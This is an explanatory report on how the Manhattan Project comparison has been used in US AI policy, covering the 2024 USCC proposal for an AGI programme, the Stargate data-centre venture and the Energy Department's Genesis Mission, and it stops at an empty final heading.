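# Stargate, the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project comparison in US AI policy

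## What did the 2024 proposal ask for, and what became of it?

The Manhattan Project was the secret US wartime programme, run by the Army from 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. Since 2024, American officials, commentators and executives have used it as a model, or at least as a name, for government action on artificial intelligence. The comparison gained official standing in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, "the Commission") urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China. Others later applied it to two quite different projects: Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, and the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Any judgement on whether either carried out the 2024 proposal must start from its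 text, which is short and leaves much unspecified.

### The Commission and its first recommendation

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade with China. Party leaders in both houses appoint its twelve members. It holds hearings, takes classified briefings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations, but it cannot make policy or award funding. In *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its stance on China as generally hardline and noted that its recommendations are often not adopted. However, the Commission says a 2018 law included many of its 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment.

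The 2024 report went to Congress on November 19, two weeks after the presidential election. According to the opening letter of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve members voted for it and chose ten of their 32 recommendations as the most important. The AGI programme was first on that list, although only one of the six public hearings behind the report dealt with emerging technologies. The others covered matters such as consumer goods, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling.

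The USCC asked Congress, in the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and said they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Specifically, it asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with corresponding funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", and to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", the highest priority label in US defence procurement.

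The proposal contains little else. Its definition is awkward because a system exactly as good as people in every domain would meet the first half and fail the second. This would hardly matter in a think-tank paper, but when a programme pays companies to deliver something, somebody has to decide when they have delivered it.

### How the instruments would work

Congress usually takes two steps to "establish and fund" a programme. An authorising law creates the programme, puts a department in charge and sets its purpose. A separate appropriation supplies the money, normally for one year. The Commission did not specify a department or an amount. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report from the day of publication, that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

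Federal law generally bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not yet approved, so a company that builds a data centre for the government on a one-year contract risks losing the project in next year's budget. Under a multiyear contract, the agency commits to several years of purchases at once, usually up to five, and the company can collect a cancellation payment if Congress later withholds the funds. That makes it easier for the company to borrow, hire and order equipment early. Congress grants this power sparingly, mostly for ships, aircraft and missiles, and the Pentagon's multiyear statute requires a stable design without excessive technical risk. AGI could hardly have met either condition in 2024, which is presumably why the Commission wanted the authority to be "broad".

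The DX rating is the higher of two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Orders with the lower grade, DO, take priority over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take priority over both. A supplier must normally accept a rated order, rearrange its schedule to meet the delivery date, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. For example, if a data-centre builder placed a DX order with a maker of large electrical transformers that had a two-year backlog, the maker would have to fill it before the orders of utilities that had been waiting for months, and its steel supplier would have to prioritise the steel for that order too.

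The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a short list of programmes, including nuclear missiles. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a far wider category that could include chips, memory, turbines and cooling equipment. Since most defence orders carry the lower rating, a DX rating that broad would put AI companies ahead of much of the military as well as the civilian economy. It would do less to settle disputes among AI companies, because orders with equal ratings are ranked by delivery date. Washington also cannot use the system to compel factories abroad, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips.

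The two instruments address real obstacles, uncertain demand in one case and scarce equipment in the other. Neither settles who would own the finished system, who could use it, or how it would be guarded. The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would end up holding something, but the Commission did not specify what.

### Kuiken's explanation and the first objections

In a February 2025 interview with Axios, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave the fullest public account of what the Commission had in mind. Asked what the project would involve, he said, "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". He said the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as precedents, describing both as contracts with industry to reach a fixed objective.

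The interviewer also raised the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He granted that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss. His first point is about who owns the system, so it doesn't address the worry that no owner could control it. His second leaves the problem until the programme is under way. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, was asked about regulation in the same interview and said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

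Critics had pointed out the same gap as soon as the report came out. They noted that the recommendation contained nothing on AI safety, although the Commission asked elsewhere in its list for an investigation of safety testing for imported consumer products and medical devices. They also found the evidence that China was racing to AGI thin. By their count, the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times in nearly 800 pages, always in passages recommending the American programme.

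The Commission's own account of the competition makes the second complaint hard to dismiss. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck" across critical technologies overall, with the lead varying by technology. The Commission put the United States ahead in AI models. Kuiken's argument did not really depend on evidence of a race, because he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead.

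This makes some sense as a precaution, and it gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Schriver called the timing of the disclosure "really quite helpful" to an administration weighing tighter export controls. But a strong model from a private company is weak evidence of a state programme to reach AGI. If the government should act as if the rival were racing, whatever the intelligence shows, the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in almost any technology.

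### What the wartime project was

Kuiken's history is about half right. Industry did do most of the work on the atomic bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, pointed out that Hanford and Oak Ridge, the sites that produced the plutonium and enriched uranium, took around 80% of the project's money. Los Alamos, the laboratory most people associate with the project, took about 4%. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, therefore treats the project as a feat of engineering and construction more than of science. A programme that spent most of its money on data centres and power supply would resemble it in that respect.

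Under the Manhattan Project's contracts, though, private firms built and ran plants that the government owned. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and operated the Hanford works for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. The Army was the only customer, and the only product was a bomb that an aircraft could carry, which nobody planned to sell to the public. Everyone involved could also agree on whether the bomb worked, and the July 1945 test in New Mexico left no doubt that it did. The 2024 proposal's definition of AGI, by contrast, contradicts itself, and its prospective contractors already sold AI to millions of customers.

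The proposal differed from the Manhattan Project even more over secrecy, because the Commission was asking Congress, in a published report, to back such a project openly. President Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds because, as his science adviser Vannevar Bush told him, defending the request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Officials sent inquisitive members of Congress away, and later told a few members about the project so that they would approve the money and keep the others quiet. Wellerstein pointed out that nobody could have publicly called for the original Manhattan Project, because its security officers would have silenced them.

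Secrecy also hid the cost. In December 1942 Bush guessed that the project would cost $400 million, but it ended up costing about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's prices. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and the great majority did not know what they were making. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply.

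The Manhattan Project was also justified by fear of a rival, in its case the fear among American scientists and officials that Germany would build a bomb. Germany had looked into the possibility but never committed the people or materials that a production programme would have needed. The American project continued anyway, and its target shifted from Germany to Japan with little debate. Wellerstein allowed that a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb might justify another Manhattan Project, "with its warts and all". Supporters of the 2024 proposal could reply that a Chinese lead in AGI would be such a threat. They would still have to show that China was seeking that lead, a point on which the first critics had challenged them.

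### The Commission's later reports

A year later, the AGI programme no longer appeared in the public text of the Commission's recommendations. The eighth of the 28 items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single sentence referring Congress to a classified annex for a recommendation "relating to U.S.-China advanced technology competition". USCC's *Recommendations* page ranks this item second among that year's ten key recommendations.

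The one sentence does not show whether the AGI programme had become secret. Secrecy would suit the Manhattan Project comparison, and an item on AGI would fit the heading. But chips, quantum computing and cyber operations would fit the heading too, and the Commission has long used classified annexes for material from its secret briefings.

The Commission's public recommendations on AI in 2025 covered other subjects. It wanted tracking technology on advanced chips, and it wanted foreign customers to rent access to such chips through the cloud instead of buying them, so that American companies could check who was using them. It also wanted a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. The recommendation closest to the 2024 proposal was "Quantum First", in which the Commission set 2030 as a national deadline for useful quantum computing and asked for significant funding. The reasoning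 was similar, but this time the Commission stated that it was making an assumption. For the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work.

During 2026 the Commission's attention moved towards the everyday use of AI and the data behind it. In March USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it focused on the open models that Chinese developers release, which anyone can download and run. Because these models need less computing power, the paper argued, China can use them across its factories and collect industrial data, so controls on the chips used for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage.

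By August, Kuiken himself had a different priority. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网) based on a Reuters story, reports that he called for a national data strategy and a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset. According to the article, he called this the Commission's most important recommendation. The account is second-hand and hostile to the Commission, but the remark fits what came next.

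The annual report of November 18, 2026 has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its bid to control the whole range of AI technology, from chips to models. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) page lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. Both had defended the AGI programme to Axios and now led the body that had proposed it, but the summary of the 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) does not include the programme. The AI recommendations in that summary would require independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone used Chinese open models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. A new "American data initiative" would coordinate how the federal government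 manages its data.

The Commission had also become more confident about hardware. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes its finding that the gap in computing power was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". This claim is narrower than "neck and neck" in 2024, which covered many technologies, so the two do not strictly conflict. But commissioners who believed that export controls were holding China back had less reason to ask for a crash programme.

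### What Congress did instead

There is no public sign that Congress established or funded a programme to build AGI. It took a much smaller step in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025 and required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading, assess what rival countries are doing, and draft policy on how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and keep them under human oversight. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

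This was at least a law that treated AGI as a serious matter for defence planning, and it covered risk and oversight, which the Commission had left out. But the committee it provided for cannot place large orders with AI companies, and the act gave AI equipment no general claim to a DX rating.

By the autumn of 2026, the argument in Washington had largely reversed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a month in which the main dispute was whether to slow frontier AI development, after public warnings from people at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Congress was as reluctant to restrain the companies as it had been to hire them for a race. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord with company executives.

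China remained a worry, but the concern became more commercial. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models in the American economy, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The phrase could have come from the 2024 proposal, but it responds to a different shortage. The investigators found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open model could compete at the same price.

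## How did the comparison spread in 2025, from Stargate to the Energy Department?

Two months after the Commission published its proposal, three company chiefs joined President Donald Trump at the White House to announce a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Journalists and analysts called it a Manhattan Project, some of them the same day, though the company chiefs had not. A month later, the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, applied the phrase to the whole American AI effort.

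### The announcement of January 21, 2025

On his first full day back in office, Trump appeared with Larry Ellison, executive chairman of the software company Oracle; Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), he introduced Stargate as a new company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately".

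The companies were more careful in their joint statement, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). They wrote that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI and would start deploying $100 billion at once, although they still had to "finalize definitive agreements". Son also called the $500 billion a goal. He told the room that he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. His account gives no indication that anyone calculated the figure from construction costs.

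The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son was chairman. The Israeli business site CTech reported in *Project Stargate* that OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $19 billion, and that Oracle and MGX would each invest $7 billion. The total of $52 billion is about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full sum, so other investors and lenders would have to supply the rest.

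Ellison said that ten buildings were already going up in Abilene, Texas, and that the number would grow to 20. Land clearing there began in May 2024, long before the announcement, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company filings. Ellison nevertheless told Trump that the project would "simply be impossible" without him.

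Son and Altman did mention AGI, the goal of the 2024 proposal. Son expected it "very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow, and Altman was pleased that it would "get built here". But both men offered it as a reason to build data centres, and the companies did not commit to delivering AGI to the government or anyone else.

### What the government put in

Trump offered help with electricity and permits. He said he would assist "through emergency declarations" and make it easy for the companies to generate power at their own sites. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, Trump said he would not, because he wanted that land opened up. Part of his offer therefore continued Biden's policy. Just Security noted that Biden had signed the order, which covered defence and energy department sites, only a week before leaving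 office.

Trump did not offer money. Nover, in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, described a privately funded joint venture and quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the event was "more about branding it with the White House imprimatur" than about any real role for Trump. The market research firm TBR, however, wrote in *The Stargate Project* that Trump had "approved funding" and that the venture had significant financial backing from the US government. Nothing in the transcript or the companies' statement supports this, and none of the four equity funders was part of the federal government.

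### Who called it a Manhattan Project

TBR's mistake matters because its article was subtitled "A Manhattan Project for the AI era", and the comparison would have been much closer if Washington had been paying. The technology site BGR made the comparison on the day Stargate was announced, in the headline *New $500 Billion Stargate Initiative Is Basically The Manhattan Project For AI*, but didn't discuss it in the article. CTech's writer developed it further, likening Trump to Roosevelt and Altman to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The writer argued that the world should no more want China to lead in AI than it would have wanted Nazi Germany to get the bomb first, and also described Stargate as a political victory for Trump because it needed no direct government spending.

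Neither Trump nor any of the three executives used the words "Manhattan Project" at the White House, and the companies left them out of their statement too. Trump did mention China, but as one competitor among several, and he spoke mostly about investment and jobs. When Altman and Ellison described what the machines were for, they talked about curing cancer, and a company that hopes to sell AI to hospitals has little reason to compare itself to a bomb programme.

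Goldman (2025) dissented early from the comparison in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*. Goldman wrote that the wartime project had government backing and rested on science that physicists understood well, while Stargate's investors were betting private money on an outcome that nobody could define.

### Did they have the money?

Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, wrote within hours that "they don't have the money" and claimed to know that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion. Musk also owned xAI, a rival of OpenAI, so he had an obvious interest in the venture's failure. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and said he hoped Musk would put the country ahead of his own companies, but he gave no figures.

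Events over the next six months partly supported Musk's claim. The Decoder reported that by the middle of 2025, the venture between OpenAI and SoftBank had not built or contracted for a single data centre since January. OpenAI was still getting computing power through direct deals with other companies, including an agreement to pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year, starting in three years. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted that the data centres were apparently being built outside the joint venture and without SoftBank, although Altman and OpenAI called them "Stargate Sites".

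The name Stargate came to refer to more than the company Trump had announced. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025), Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites, and by then OpenAI called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". In April 2026, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, three years early. (One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that this meant signed contracts, and called Stargate "a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans". Two of the 10 gigawatts came from Amazon, which was not mentioned at the White House announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

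This makes it hard to say whether Stargate has delivered what was promised. The joint venture of January 2025 started late and did far less than its founders announced. If Stargate means everything OpenAI rents, the programme is large and ahead of schedule, but the total then includes deals that OpenAI might have made without the announcement.

### What had been built by late 2026

Abilene is the only site in regular use. Epoch AI estimated on November 1, 2026 that all eight of its buildings were running, with 824 megawatts reaching the computers and computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. It put the capital cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle, which owns the chips, had confirmed the delivery of six buildings on September 10, and Epoch based its estimate for the last two on the pace of the earlier ones. At Abilene's price, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts, so that figure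 was at least the right order of magnitude for the capacity OpenAI wanted.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Crusoe, the developer, announced that the site's first two buildings were operational 12 months after their frames began to go up, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. Epoch AI, however, thinks the second building was not fully running until December 2025. During that first winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time.

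Abilene will also stay smaller than Ellison said. In March 2026 OpenAI gave up a plan to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site instead. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes OpenAI's Sachin Katti as saying the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", and also mentions the suggestion that OpenAI wanted newer chips at newer campuses. Abroad, OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

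The other sites are mostly still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from April, counted seven American locations with more than nine gigawatts planned in total, close to New York City's peak demand. The one at Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory, and the town has banned future data centres. In July Epoch AI found no computers running yet at two further Texas campuses (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*; *OpenAI Stargate Milam*). SoftBank owns the chips planned for Milam County, so that campus did eventually come out of the original partnership. Shackelford County is further along with its power supply. The state permitted 620 gas engines there in November, according to Thomas (2026), *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's … Gas Power Plant*. An earlier permit, for 210 engines, had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

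The jobs claim is difficult to check because Trump did not say what kind of jobs he meant. The best guide is OpenAI's forecast for a later and much larger campus in Ohio, of about eight gigawatts. OpenAI expects that campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. At that rate, ten gigawatts of data centres would employ only about 3,000 people once construction ended.

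### Wright at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

Chris Wright, who had founded and run a fracking company, became energy secretary in early February 2025. The post put him in charge of the 17 national laboratories, several of which began in the Manhattan Project. He made the comparison on February 24, outside Oppenheimer's old house, during his first visit to Los Alamos. "AI is the next Manhattan Project," he said, according to Laskey in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*.

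At Los Alamos, Wright meant a race in which the laboratories would again do much of the work. He said it would be "equally harrowing" to come second in AI, and that Los Alamos and its sister laboratories would have to "work at high speed and be enabled to win that race". He gave defence, economics and science as the reasons. The Department of Energy's official statement the next day, *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), was milder and called AI "the next race". With it, the department published an op-ed in which Wright remembered the original project as a "frantic, secret, patriotic effort", though he did not try to revive the secrecy.

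Four days later he was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the wartime uranium site. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he told reporters, according to the local radio station WUOT's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025). This time he named China as the rival. He said it had huge resources and was "massively focused" on AI, and that the United States would lose unless it unleashed its entrepreneurs and its construction industry.

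Wright focused mostly on electricity. He said that American power production had to grow dramatically to supply AI and factories returning from abroad, and he promised that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge. He wanted Washington to help the industry "run fast and hard" and keep obstacles out of its way. The policy is coherent, but it's an odd lesson to draw in Oak Ridge, which the Army built from nothing on land it had taken from farmers. Wright kept the wartime project's urgency and the idea of competing with a rival, but gave private companies the leading role.

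### The session with OpenAI

The event at Oak Ridge was a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", which OpenAI hosted with nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes a day on which more than 1,000 scientists tried leading AI models on research problems, assessed the answers and helped to "improve future AI systems". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended in person. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* adds that Anthropic also took part.

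In the department's release, Wright again spoke of "a new Manhattan Project" and called the session an important step. Brockman's statement in the same release did not make the comparison and described putting OpenAI's technology "into the hands of our country's top scientists". His description was more accurate. That day, scientists in government laboratories tried out products that companies had already built and gave the companies useful feedback. This was sensible and gave the laboratories practice with tools they would soon use much more, but it produced no new system, and the models remained the companies' property.

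### From a speech to a slogan

In May the department repeated Wright's phrase from Los Alamos in a social media post, calling AI "the next Manhattan Project". On July 15 Wright wrote on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". Neither post included the qualifications he had made in Tennessee, so readers have to infer the meaning from context. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported the July post alongside that day's main news, Trump's announcement in Pittsburgh of $92 billion in private data-centre and energy investments. The investors included Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and the asset manager Blackstone.

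In January, commentators applied the comparison to one venture, and Wright at first tied it to the work of the laboratories. By July, it covered the whole contest, including spending by competing firms. A name this broad is useful to a politician because any investment in AI or electricity counts as progress. It also makes the claim nearly impossible to test, since a listener in July could not have told from the comparison which programme Wright meant or what would count as finishing it.

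### Federal land

The department's most concrete contribution in these months was land. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its own sites where companies might build data centres, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, and asked developers for ideas. The sites had advantages that companies could not quickly buy elsewhere, such as existing power lines and a federal landlord that wanted data centres there. In late July the department chose four sites to go first, including Oak Ridge. The companies would pay for the construction.

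OpenAI's campus is at a different site on the list, the former Cold War uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, near Piketon, Ohio. In March 2026 Wright and two other cabinet members went there to announce a ten-gigawatt data centre with SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reported that the plan included $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas-fired power, under Trump's trade and investment agreement with Japan. In August OpenAI (2026) leased about eight gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years, on a site that is partly private and partly controlled by the department. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

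The government has a larger role here than it did in January 2025, because it supplies some of the land and negotiated the agreement behind the power plant's financing, but companies carry most of the commercial risk. SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI pays only as capacity becomes ready. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the buildings, is providing credit support for roughly the first half of the campus. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

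Officials have continued to promote the project. Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, reported that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, stopped in Cincinnati in October 2026 to praise what could become the largest data centre in the world. A few days before the March announcement, rural Ohioans had filed a petition for a constitutional ban on very large data centres. OpenAI has promised that the Piketon project will pay its own energy and infrastructure costs, and on November 5 it extended a similar pledge to future campuses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) notes that the new pledge applies to campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", which would exclude any it leases, as it does at Piketon.

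## What does the Genesis Mission do, and how far has it got?

The Manhattan Project comparison became official on November 24, 2025, when Trump signed the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. The programme gives money, computing power and AI models to scientists at national laboratories, universities and companies for work on problems such as fusion energy and critical minerals. By late 2026 the Energy Department had chosen almost 300 research projects, and technology companies had promised billions of dollars' worth of help. But neither chamber of Congress had agreed to the budget the White House wanted, and little of the money agencies had announced looked new.

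### The executive order

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), says America is in a race for AI dominance and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump's comparison did not extend to cost or secrecy. The White House press release that day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead named the Apollo programme as the inspiration. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials used both comparisons at the launch.

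The mission's purpose is to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery", and most of the AI the order calls for is specialised. For example, a scientific foundation model is trained on data from a field such as chemistry, much as the model behind a chatbot is trained on text. The order also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so it goes beyond using existing tools, but it doesn't mention AGI or set a target for how capable the AI should become.

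Wright, the energy secretary, runs the mission inside his department and can appoint someone to manage it day to day. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, has that job. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

The order required Wright to list at least 20 scientific challenges in six priority domains:

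- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

He also had to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six parts: computing power, AI agents and the software to run them, simulation and prediction tools, foundation models for particular sciences, datasets, and automated equipment for experiments and manufacturing. If a chemist wanted a cheaper way to separate rare-earth metals, for example, the Platform's datasets would supply past measurements, and its supercomputers would train a foundation model on them. AI agents would use the model to propose new molecules and run simulations to discard the unpromising ones. A robotic laboratory would make and test the rest, then add the results to the data for the next round. Scientists already do most of these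 steps separately, and the Platform is supposed to connect them across agencies and under common security rules.

The order set these deadlines:

| Days after signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more from other agencies, universities and companies |
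| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review which laboratories and factories could run experiments or production under AI direction |
| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president |

Most of these tasks are inventories, plans or reviews. Only the August deadline involves a working system, and it has the softest wording. Wright must "seek to" demonstrate one, "subject to available appropriations". The order uses the phrase about appropriations six times, and a general clause near the end has the same effect. A president cannot appropriate money, so Trump could only direct agencies to use what Congress had given them or might give them later.

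### A digital twin for a fusion machine

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, leads one of the larger Genesis projects. It is building SPARC, a doughnut-shaped machine in Massachusetts that will use powerful magnets to confine a plasma hotter than the centre of the sun. The company wants SPARC to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the project as a digital twin that will "simulate and optimize operations".

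A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine, which its operators keep up to date with measurements from the real one. Before a run, they could test magnet and heating settings on the twin to see whether the plasma would stay stable, since a plasma that escapes control can damage the machine. Detailed physics simulations are usually too slow for this, so researchers run many of them in advance and train an AI model to approximate the results almost instantly. Once the machine is operating, they can compare the predictions with what the plasma actually did and correct the model.

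The government contributes money and access to scientific computing and data. The department announced $159 million for twelve such projects, an average of about $13 million each. If the twin works, the company will run SPARC better and may build a commercial power plant sooner. The project requires only an AI that can model a fusion machine.

The other awards are also specific. A team led by the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, will lead work to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. Gil said the programme was "building on extraordinary work already underway", so earlier funding will deserve some of the credit for any results.

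### Awards and company partners

Less than three weeks after Trump signed the order, the department announced the first funding, $320 million for AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The main competition, a $293 million call for proposals, drew more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. In July 2026 the department chose 278 of them, or roughly one in 18.

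Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are more prominent as partners, and the 157 taking part outnumber the universities, partly because large teams had to include a private partner. The biggest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. A place on the July list did not guarantee funding, since the department could still cancel during negotiations. In October it added the twelve larger projects and six smaller ones, bringing the first-year cohort to 297 by its count.

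Companies also contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which dates from February 2026. The Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July. In October, eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). By November the consortium had grown from about 40 organisations to about 70, and the industry total was $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The July and October figures add up to well over $2.5 billion, so they probably overlap.

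These contributions are valuable, but they are mostly computing time and access to models. The companies set the prices of their own credits, so a billion dollars' worth may cost the donor much less. The arrangement also gets scientists used to the donors' products, as OpenAI's session at Oak Ridge did in 2025.

### Did the department meet its deadlines?

Outsiders can check only some of the deadlines, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The list of challenges exists, since the department invited applications to work on them, but that doesn't show whether Kratsios had it by January 23. The reviews of computing and robotic laboratories could each have produced only an internal memo. For data, Wright only had to choose the first datasets and plan for the rest, and in November Gil told Wilkinson that making data ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

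The department probably had something to demonstrate by August 21. Earlier in 2026 Gil told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that the department would unveil a "minimum viable product", the simplest version people could use, later in the year. Wilkinson counts the unveiling of the Platform among the first year's milestones, and in July the department promised the winning teams access to it. Neither account says that the department tested the system against the order's standard, however. In mid-September the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's home page, still described the Platform as something the mission "is building".

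### What is in the $5 billion?

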